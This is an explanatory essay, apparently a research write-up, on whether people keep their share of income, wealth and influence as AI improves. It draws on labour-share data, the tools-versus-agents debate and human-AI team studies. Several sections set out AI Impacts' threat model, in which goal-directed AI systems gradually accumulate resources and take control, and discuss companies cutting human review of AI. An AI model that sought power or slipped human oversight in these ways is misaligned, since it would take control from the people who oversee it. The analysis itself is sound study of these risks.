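# Can humans keep their relative economic position as AI grows more capable?

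## What would it mean for people to keep their economic position?

Relative economic position is a person's or group's share of total income, wealth or economic influence. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some kinds of work better than people, and several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do all the economically valuable work people do. Economists who study AGI mostly ask how it would affect wages and profits, while researchers on AI risk ask whether people would keep most of the world's resources. Both groups are asking about shares, and people's share can shrink even while their income or wealth grows.

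### Absolute and relative position

Suppose a person earns $50,000 a year in a small economy whose total income is $50 million, which gives them a 0.1% share. Some time later, the economy has grown thirtyfold, to $1.5 billion, and the person earns $150,000. If prices haven't changed, the person can buy three times as much as before, so their absolute position has tripled, but their relative position has fallen by nine tenths, to 0.01% of total income.

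If a person's income grows by a factor *a* and total income by a factor *b*, their share of the total is multiplied by *a*/*b*, which is 3/30 in this example. The share falls whenever their income grows even slightly more slowly than the total. If total income grew 3% a year and the person's own grew 1%, the change in the example would take about 115 years. An economy growing 30% a year would expand thirtyfold in 13 years.

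Absolute income determines how much people can buy of goods that producers can make more of, so someone whose income has tripled might reasonably not care about the lost share. But relative income matters for things in fixed supply, such as land in the middle of a city or a controlling stake in a company. If the price of a plot of land keeps pace with total income, the person in the example can afford only a tenth as much land as before, despite earning three times as much. Influence works similarly, because the weight of a political donor or a shareholder depends on how much everyone else puts in.

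### How much of US income goes to workers

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of companies, land, buildings and machines. Gross domestic income is the total earned from production in a country. In the United States, employee compensation (wages plus benefits) was 49.6% of this total in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which credits Commerce Department data.

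The Bureau of Economic Analysis' official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income*, starts at 49.5% in 1929, peaks at 58.4% in 1970 and is at 50.9% for 2025. International Business Times describes 2026 as on course to fall below half. That would be the first such year since 1929, though the article calls it the first since records began.

The other half of the total includes more than profit. DBnomics' *Table 1.11. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income*, a copy of the Bureau's accounts, also lists depreciation (the wearing out of buildings and equipment) and the surplus of government enterprises. Self-employed people's earnings also fall outside employee compensation, although much of that income is payment for work. Subtracting 49.6 from 100 therefore overstates what owners receive.

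A separate measure, which covers businesses outside farming, put the labour share at 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the same series stood at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010.

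None of these figures means that workers became poorer. The link between pay and the labour share is simple arithmetic:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours worked) / (price of output × quantity of output) = real hourly pay / output per hour

Real pay here means pay divided by the price of output. Workers' share of output falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay, even if both are growing. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose 0.7% and output per hour rose 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, not the price of output, so the gap between these figures only approximates the change in the share. In the third quarter itself, real gross domestic income rose at an annual rate of 4.4%, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate)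 and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Real hourly pay rose at a rate of 1.0% with hours worked unchanged, so workers as a group gained a little in absolute terms but lost ground relative to total income.

About two thirds of the decline in compensation's share of gross domestic income between 1970 and 2025 had happened by 2019, when the share was 53.3%. Businesses didn't have today's AI systems then, so those systems can't have caused that part of the decline, and these numbers don't measure AI's effect.

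### Whose position, and held by what means

The labour share covers only one of the ways people hold an economic position. A person can receive income as pay for work, as a return on property, or as a transfer, which is money that a government, relative or charity gives without asking for work or property in return. Many people combine these sources. For example, a retired teacher may draw a state pension, collect dividends and give private lessons.

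These incomes depend on different things. Wages last as long as someone finds the work worth buying at that price. Income from ownership can continue after the owner's work has lost its value, provided courts and governments keep enforcing the owner's property rights. Transfers last as long as whoever controls the money keeps choosing to pay them, and for public benefits that is whoever controls the state. A society in which nobody could earn a wage might still support everyone through transfers, but the recipients would lose one source of bargaining power because they could no longer withhold work that others needed.

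Humanity as a whole could keep its economic position while most people lose theirs. Nearly all income from capital now ultimately goes to people, as shareholders, pension savers or citizens whose governments own assets. When the US labour share falls, income moves from people who live mainly by work to people who own a great deal, but humanity's share relative to AI systems stays close to 100%. In principle, the labour share could fall to zero while humans still owned everything, with a small number of families owning almost all of it.

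The opposite failure is harder to see in official statistics. An AI system might make the important decisions in a company that people still own. The income would count as human income, but much of the influence would have passed to the AI system. Influence is also not necessarily zero-sum, whereas one party's share of income can grow only if another's shrinks. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that "control" is a vague notion that writers on AI treat as zero-sum without good reason.

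### Unmodified people, tools and augmentation

"People" can mean unmodified or augmented humans. An unmodified human is someone whose brain and body have not been changed by technology, though they may use any external tool, from a pencil to the best AI system available. An augmented human is someone whose own abilities have been improved by a change to the brain or body, such as an implant or genetic selection before birth. An engineer who hands calculations to an AI system is still unmodified, but would be augmented if they had an implant that improved their memory, whether or not they used the AI system.

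The distinction matters for a person's relative position. If a person can buy a tool, a rival usually can too, and an AI system may be able to use it with no person involved. A change to the brain belongs to the person who has it, but it takes a medical procedure or, for genetic selection, a generation. Not all writers use this vocabulary. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* describes humans "augmented" with state-of-the-art technology, including other AI systems, but most of these people would be unmodified people with very good tools.

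### What IQ and correlations measure

Much of the evidence on whether ability brings wealth comes from comparisons between people, many of which rely on IQ. An IQ score measures how a person performs relative to others of the same age. Test designers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above the average.

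An IQ score expresses a rank, so ratios between scores mean nothing. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The scale is also not useful beyond the human population. If scores followed a perfect bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of roughly 195. An AI system's "IQ of 1,000" would correspond to no rank, and nobody could deduce from it how much better than a person the system was at anything.

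A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together across a group, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 means the two quantities rise together exactly along a straight line. If the correlation between IQ and income were 0.3, an invented figure, people one standard deviation above average in IQ would have incomes 0.3 standard deviations above average, on average. Differences in IQ would account statistically for 0.3 squared, or 9%, of the variation in income, and other factors, including luck, would account for the remaining 91%.

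The correlation alone does not give an amount of money. For that one also needs the spread of incomes:

average extra income per IQ point = correlation × (standard deviation of income / standard deviation of IQ)

If incomes had a standard deviation of $40,000, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that people with 15 more IQ points earned $12,000 more a year on average. If the standard deviation were $80,000, the same correlation would mean $24,000 more. A correlation also doesn't establish cause, since parents' wealth, for instance, might raise both test scores and earnings. And a relationship found among people who score between 70 and 140 may not hold for something far outside that range.

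### The argument that AI would gain resources gradually

The worry that humanity as a whole might lose its position to AI systems is part of a longer argument about existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lays out the argument as a series of premises. The argument starts from two assumptions: that humanity will develop superhuman AI, meaning systems that match the best people at nearly every task and clearly surpass them at some, and that nobody will make a special effort to reduce the danger. According to the argument, some of these systems would be goal-directed, meaning they would systematically choose actions that make certain states of the world more likely. Their goals would probably be very bad by human standards, and a population of such systems would end up in control of the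 future.

That control could come suddenly or gradually. In the sudden version, an AI system designs some overwhelming technology or rapidly improves itself, and destroys humanity. In the gradual version, there is no such event, and AI systems accumulate power and resources over time because their greater intelligence would make these "more available to the AI systems than to humans on average".

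This gradual premise can be separated from the rest of the argument. It does not require AI systems to have bad goals, since a system that managed a charity's investments very well could also increase the share of wealth it directs. The premise is in effect a prediction about relative economic position, and it could come true without anyone seeing a takeover in any single year. Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of all resources and increase their holdings by 10% a year, while people increase theirs by 3%. After ten years the AI systems hold just under 2%. After about 70 years they hold half, and people are nearly eight times richer than they were at the start.

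The example depends on a lasting advantage in growth. If greater intelligence doubled the AI systems' holdings only once, their share would go from 1% to about 2% and stay there. Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, examines this point using two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David. One might believe that if Charlotte has more control than David today, her share will tend to grow. One might also believe that if Charlotte is more intelligent, her share will grow even though David begins with more of everything else. The gradual argument rests on the belief about intelligence, while the belief about control would favour people, who start out with nearly all the money, legal rights and offices. Grace knows of no theoretical reason why intelligence should outweigh such advantages in the long run.

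In Grace's view, an AI system somewhat more capable than a person would do best by selling its work, and would gain power mainly through its wages. Grace compares a genius in the stone age, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's power comes mostly from a stock of knowledge, goods and institutions that other people built up, and an individual's work buys a small piece of it. Someone twice as clever as everybody else would get a larger piece of the same stock, but would not have technology twice as good. Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems would receive no wages and that the proceeds of their work would go to their human owners, in which case economic shares would shift mainly between people.

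This weakens the gradual argument but does not refute it. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's accumulated information and at coordinating with one another. If people keep building hardware, AI systems will presumably at some point become numerous enough to do most of the world's thinking, however clever each one is. How much a more capable system gains also depends on the kind of work, and it gains little where people already perform close to the best possible level. In a contest such as a lawsuit or a struggle for market share, a small edge can decide who wins even when the total to be won stays the same, so people could lose relative position there without any growth to compensate them.

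AI Impacts calls the overall argument "suggestive but not watertight" and holds that its success depends on quantities. Two of the replies concern the size of the human disadvantage. One is that people will have the same technologies as the AI systems, so an AI system should be compared with a person who has the latest tools. The other, which Grace bases on comparisons between people, is that higher intelligence brings only a modest advantage in income and power.

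## If people have the same AI tools, does the gap close?

One reply is that people will share AI systems' technology, so AI systems should be compared with people who have the tools of the same period. Grace gives the example of an AI system that made pictures in late 2022. It would have worked much faster than an artist of 2015, but artists in late 2022 also had image generators, so its lead over them might have been slight. Grace calls human-level capability "a moving target".

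The argument compares two ways of using AI. Tool AI, such as an image generator, carries out steps that a person chooses and directs. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The argument runs as follows:

1. What people can do depends on their tools, so human ability rises as tools improve.
2. The fair comparison for an AI agent is therefore a person who has the best tools of the same date.
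3. Whenever AI agents gain an ability, people can get a tool with that ability at about the same time.
4. AI agents will therefore never be far ahead of people with tools, and people's share of income and wealth will not fall far.

It seems reasonable to count people together with their tools. But the conclusion that the gap closes also requires two doubtful assumptions: that a person with a tool can do about as much as an agent with the same ability, and that people who produce as much also earn as much.

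### Why an agent might still do better

Grace gives three reasons why an agent might outperform a person who has a tool of the same ability. First, such a tool may not exist, for instance if training a system to that level always turns it into an agent. Second, an agent can fit every step of a project to the final goal, while a tool that handles one step has only its instructions. If a shopkeeper who wants higher profits asks a tool for an umbrella advertisement, the tool may produce an excellent one, but an agent running the whole shop might have checked the stock and advertised raincoats instead. Third, a tool is clumsier to use than one's own mind. People who can multiply large numbers in their heads do it often, but people who need a calculator mostly don't bother.

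Grace is unsure how much the missing tools and the final goal would matter, and thinks the clumsy interface matters mainly in brief, fast and unimportant tasks. Being good at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it probably doesn't improve their large financial decisions, because they have time to use a calculator for those.

Grace concludes from this that people with tools might still lose ground, but that a smaller gap would make the loss slower and easier to offset, for example by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage. In the earlier example, AI systems' holdings grew 10% a year and took about 70 years to go from 1% to half of all resources. At 5% a year, that would take about 240 years.

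### The claim that better AI makes people more able

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They describe a future in which people and organisations stay in charge and controlling AI becomes a growing part of most jobs. They expect people to keep up because, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they think human abilities come more from mastery of tools, including AI, than from biology, so better AI often makes people more able too.

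In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) imagines a time traveller from the ancient past. People today would seem superintelligent to the visitor, although their brains are no better than the visitor's. Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and thinks people can make sure they win.

The time traveller and a modern person have similar brains but different tools and education, so the example shows how much tools and learning matter. A person and an AI agent with the same software would differ in their minds instead, and the example doesn't show how far apart they would be.

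That depends partly on how far AI can exceed human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially teams with simple automated tools. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never based the limit on biology. They think some forecasting error is unavoidable, and that a trained team with good data can already achieve almost all the accuracy possible.

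Even if they are right about accuracy, speed and cost matter too. A system that forecast no better than a team of experts, but took a second and cost a cent, could still take over most of the team's paid work.

### When the person is the slowest part

A person who uses a tool still has to do part of the work. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI, with nine spent on routine work and one on judgement, such as deciding what a customer needs and checking the result. A tool that does the routine work 100 times faster cuts the nine hours to 0.09, but the person still spends an hour on judgement, so the task takes 1.09 hours. An agent that does the whole task 100 times faster, and judges as well as the person, takes 0.1 hours.

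| Speed of the AI relative to a person | Person with the tool | Agent alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 hours | 1 hour | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours | 0.1 hours | 10.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 hours | 0.01 hours | 100.9 |

If human judgement makes up a fraction *h* of the original task and the AI is *s* times as fast as a person, then:

ratio = 1 + *h* × (*s* − 1)

The person and the agent have equally fast AI in every row of the table, yet the ratio grows almost in proportion to the AI's speed. Because *h* is 0.1 in the example, the tool can't make the person more than ten times faster than they were without it, however fast it becomes. Grace's calculator has the same limitation. Fetching it hardly matters in a decision that takes a week, but it would be most of the work if everything else took a second.

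The person could narrow the gap by spending less than an hour on judgement. But to take at most twice as long as an agent that is 1,000 times faster than a person, they would have to cut that hour to about 40 seconds, which would leave nearly all the decisions to the AI.

The result changes if the slow hour is spent waiting for a customer to answer instead of thinking. The agent has to wait too, so the agent and the person both take 1.09 hours. If half the hour is waiting and half is thinking, the agent can be at most twice as fast as the person. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Where delays like these take up most of the time, agents gain little from thinking faster.

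*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software development into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that the team can take responsibility for. It cites *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents increased the number of lines of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%.

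If lines of code measured speed exactly, these figures would imply that writing code had been about a quarter of the work. Even instant code would then raise releases by only about 36%. The estimate of a quarter is rough, since more lines don't always mean more progress, but it is consistent with earlier research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, which found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Supervising agents also takes effort. Simon Willison, a prominent developer, reports that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

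Narayanan and Kapoor see this as good news for engineers, because deciding and delivering still need people. They expect this to last because once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every company can delegate it. That decision then no longer gives any company an advantage, and engineers move on to harder ones.

But a company could also see the work people do as its main source of delay. It has to accept that delay as long as no agent can both decide and deliver well. If agents learn to do both, a competitor that leaves people out will be much faster. That speed may not be an advantage if people's judgement still improves the result, and researchers have measured whether it does for many tasks.

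### Using a tool and earning from it

A person who produced as much as an agent might still earn less. Suppose a translator earns $200 a day by translating 5 pages at $40 each. With a new AI tool that costs $50 a day, the translator can do 50 pages. If nobody else has the tool and the price stays at $40 a page, the translator takes in $2,000 a day and keeps $1,950 after paying for the tool.

If every translator can buy the tool, they will undercut one another. If they could earn $200 a day in other jobs, people will move into translation while it pays more than that, and the price will fall to about $5 a page. A day's work of fifty pages then brings in $250, of which $50 goes to the tool's owner and $200 to the translator. The translator produces ten times as much as before for the same pay.

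Customers get most of the benefit through lower prices, and the translator also gains when other goods become cheaper. But the translator used to receive everything customers paid, and now a fifth of it goes to the tool's owner. A translator who held shares in the tool's maker would get some of that money back, but as an owner rather than a user. Only people whose AI remained better than their competitors' could keep earning a premium from using it.

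An agent that does the whole job could reduce the translator's pay further. If its owner charged $70 a day and it also translated 50 pages a day, the price could fall to $1.40 a page. A translator who matched that price would keep $20 a day after paying for the tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the software engineer of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. The comparison works less well for income, because a crane operator can lift hundreds of times as much as a labourer with bare hands but doesn't earn hundreds of times as much. Building firms pay the operator for a skill that other people can learn, and they pay the crane's owner for the use of the crane.

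Narayanan and Kapoor also report that US statistics have separated programmers, who mainly execute plans, from software engineers for more than two decades. Programming has shrunk as an occupation and pays much less. They think demand for engineers may grow, because people buy far more software when it becomes cheaper. That could keep engineers in work and even raise their pay, but their share of income would still fall if payments to the owners of AI grew faster. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Susskind (2025) argues that some work would remain for people even if machines were more productive at every economically useful task, but that no economic law guarantees it would pay enough to live on.

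### Will people keep the role of deciding?

People might still avoid most of this competition by refusing to let AI agents act alone, and Grace thinks distrust will give them a reason to refuse. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave in a particular case. A system with slightly wrong goals is less useful, and a system with the right goals is still risky to rely on if nobody can confirm that it has them. AI Impacts adds that employers may prefer to hire someone less able to seize control of the organisation. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will do every task that people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the rest because of "unknown unknowns".

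Distrust protects these jobs only while checking the AI is worth the cost. Suppose a human review costs $100, and each failure it would catch costs $10,000. The review pays for itself if it prevents more than one failure per 100 tasks. If AI improves to one such failure per 1,000 tasks, skipping the review saves $100 a task and costs $10 on average. Reviews would last much longer where failures are very expensive. If a failure cost $100 million, the review would be worth paying for until failures fell below one per million tasks.

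For now, AI reliability is improving slowly. Narayanan reports tests of models that three leading AI companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes how consistently a model performs and whether it can detect its own failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such obstacles to keep the spread of AI slow. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this. It also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without making sure its goals match human ones.

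The law could keep people in charge even where they no longer improve the result. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to hold people accountable through norms, liability and regulation, and that much of this is already in place. Their forecast therefore depends on political choices, and they call it "as much a prescription as a prediction". Some critics think paying people to stay in control would be too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stories about badly supervised agents deleting company databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual. But companies supervise today's agents because those agents often fail. Companies may supervise them less once supervision makes the company ten times slower and rarely catches a mistake. Narayanan accepts that people may be unable to stay ahead in some distant future.

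Susskind thinks the argument for requiring a human decision can hold up as AI improves only if it doesn't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they make better decisions would have to change their mind once machines did better, while someone who believes that only a person should sentence another person could keep that view however good machines become.

A person can also keep a formal role while making few of the decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most or all big decisions to AI. Such executives could keep their titles and salaries but lose most of their influence.

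If the law required a person to approve an AI system's decisions, companies would have to pay for the approval even if it added nothing. The fee would depend on how many people were allowed to give it. If any adult could, competition would push the fee down, as it did for the translators, but a small licensed profession could charge a lot. In both cases, the income would last only as long as lawmakers kept the rule.

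## Do people still add anything when they work with AI?

Unless the law reserves a job for people, an employer has reason to pay someone to work with an AI system only if the two together do better than the system alone. A team can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI. Chess has the longest record of this comparison. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards people and computers playing together did better than computers alone.

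### How long people helped computers play chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including chess programs. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament in June 2005 with four chess programs and three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and another strong player, who also had computers. Some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points above theirs, a gap at which the weaker player would normally score about one point in 300 games. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware, had already been eliminated.

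The amateurs' win mainly showed that skill at using engines could matter more than skill at chess, since most of their rivals had engines too. The full series of eight tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008, is better evidence of what people added, because some entrants let an engine play alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of a person and a machine, called "centaurs", consistently took first place, although engines already played better than any person.

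In freestyle chess, teams of humans and engines were sometimes only slightly better than engines alone. Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine running alone on 32 processors won the qualifying stage of the sixth event. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same move as a stronger, later engine, but their errors were no smaller on average.

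By 2013 some chess players thought people no longer helped engines in 90-minute games, according to Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). They thought people still helped when they had a day for each move, but had been useless for some time in games of a minute or less. A tournament the next year suggests they were slightly too pessimistic about the 90-minute games. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between mixed teams and engines alone after 18 of the 29 rounds. The mixed teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, an advantage of about 40 rating points. They had played White, which moves first, in 54 of the games and in 20 of their wins. They had no advantage over a privately developed engine on very powerful hardware, winning four games against it, losing four and drawing 22.

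People working with chess engines contributed by preparing openings, comparing the engines' recommendations when they differed, and deciding which positions to give more computing time. But they also made mistakes, and the engines lost time while people operated them.

Those drawbacks matter less in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he could still beat the Russian champion in 2017 with an opening move that engines had overlooked because it seemed at first glance to lose a piece. He writes that engines based on neural networks then became so strong that wins were rare.

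In the 32nd final, played from 2020 to 2022, one of Edwards's two wins came from a clerical error and the other from an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Excluding such games, the remaining 120 produced one ordinary win, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because a former champion had died during the tournament. Tani (2025) told the game's international federation in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that ten players shared the title. A year later, 54% of the games in the following final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

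The draws show that the players' efforts hardly ever decide a game any more. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in the final and failed. The draws don't prove that the players add nothing, because two opponents who both improve on their engines would also draw if the engines already played almost perfectly. But Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now does even the choosing between engines, which the 2013 article had expected to remain useful longer than most other human contributions.

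### When a person makes the AI's answers worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed tasks such as classifying images or detecting fake reviews. The paper reports the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

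On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Teams outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
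|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so a person could correct the AI's mistakes but could also overrule it when it was right. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils, then:

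team accuracy = *p* + *c* × (1 − *p*) − *s* × *p*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones (*s* = 0.02). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 93.2%. If a better AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer, with the same skill, lowers accuracy to about 97.5%, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The reviewer lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than *c*/(*c* + *s*) of the time, which is about 96% in this example.

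Shoresh and Loewenstein found something similar in simulated chess teams. They paired an engine trained to play like a strong amateur with another engine, and had a third program choose between their moves whenever they disagreed. When the two engines were about equally strong, the team played better than either alone. As the second engine improved, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Even then, the amateur-like engine suggested some moves that would have helped the team, but identifying them took a program that simulated both partners and the opponent, which no program could do in a real game.

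### Have newer AI systems changed the result?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used systems that sort things into categories and were done before the most capable language models existed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. These findings gave some reason to expect the loss to disappear as people began to work with systems that can explain and discuss their answers.

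In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The agents included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. People would usually find it harder to improve on a stronger AI's results.

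Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work may not be the cause, since those experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the reviewer example. A person who does a separate part of the work adds to what the AI produces, whereas a second opinion on the same question may only replace a right answer with a wrong one. The 2024 analysis also found better results for creating things, such as text, than for choosing among fixed options, although the gain from teamwork in creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

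Some recent experiments find that people improve on AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order after seeing advice from a language model that had received a standard formula's recommendation. They scored about 10% higher than a person with the formula or the model with the formula, whichever did better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

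Such experiments can also miss some of what people contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that a person and an AI could each attempt alone, so they left out work that needs both.

### Diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written descriptions. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

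A second trial had a better result for the doctors. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to give. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so they benefited from the AI but still added nothing measurable to it.

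Both trials used written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient and picked out the important facts. In a clinic, a doctor has to do that first, and an AI system that only receives text depends on how well the doctor does it. The trials therefore mainly measured the value of a doctor's second opinion and left out the value of gathering the facts.

### Is human review holding software back?

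Software companies use AI on a much larger scale than these experiments, but there is no comparable company of AI agents working alone to measure them against. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the GitHub study behind Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 30% more releases, followed developers through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects.

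The 180% increase in commits includes unattended agents, but the 30% increase in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which can't release software themselves. Even so, with the first two kinds of tool, 140% more commits led to only about 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At that elasticity, if code and human effort mattered equally at the start, ten times as much code with no more human effort would raise output at that stage by only 26%, and a hundred times as much code would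 add almost nothing more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers could link an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI. The rest was a company-wide rise that AI may or may not have caused.

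Review couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company mostly dealt with this by using AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

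If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that the AI reviewers missed, developers should have had to undo more changes afterwards, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures would miss some defects and code that is hard to maintain.

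Human review limited output at this company, but the limit was partly a choice. Managers could relax it by asking less of people, and any damage was too small or too slow to show up in the data. Unless skipped reviews later prove harmful, reviewers in that situation have little bargaining power, even though their work is in short supply.

Open-source AI projects show the same change, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the typical rate for AI-written ones was about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for who contributed the changes. But people reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from the most heavily automated contributors.

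People may also limit the value of software through how much they use it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major online stores but no increase in total use of new apps. Either many of the new apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and faster review wouldn't solve either problem.

### Mathematics with and without a guide

Computers can check a formal proof, so a mathematician isn't always needed to confirm that an AI system's result is correct. A mathematician may still help to find the proof. In several results from late 2026, people gave the AI differing amounts of guidance.

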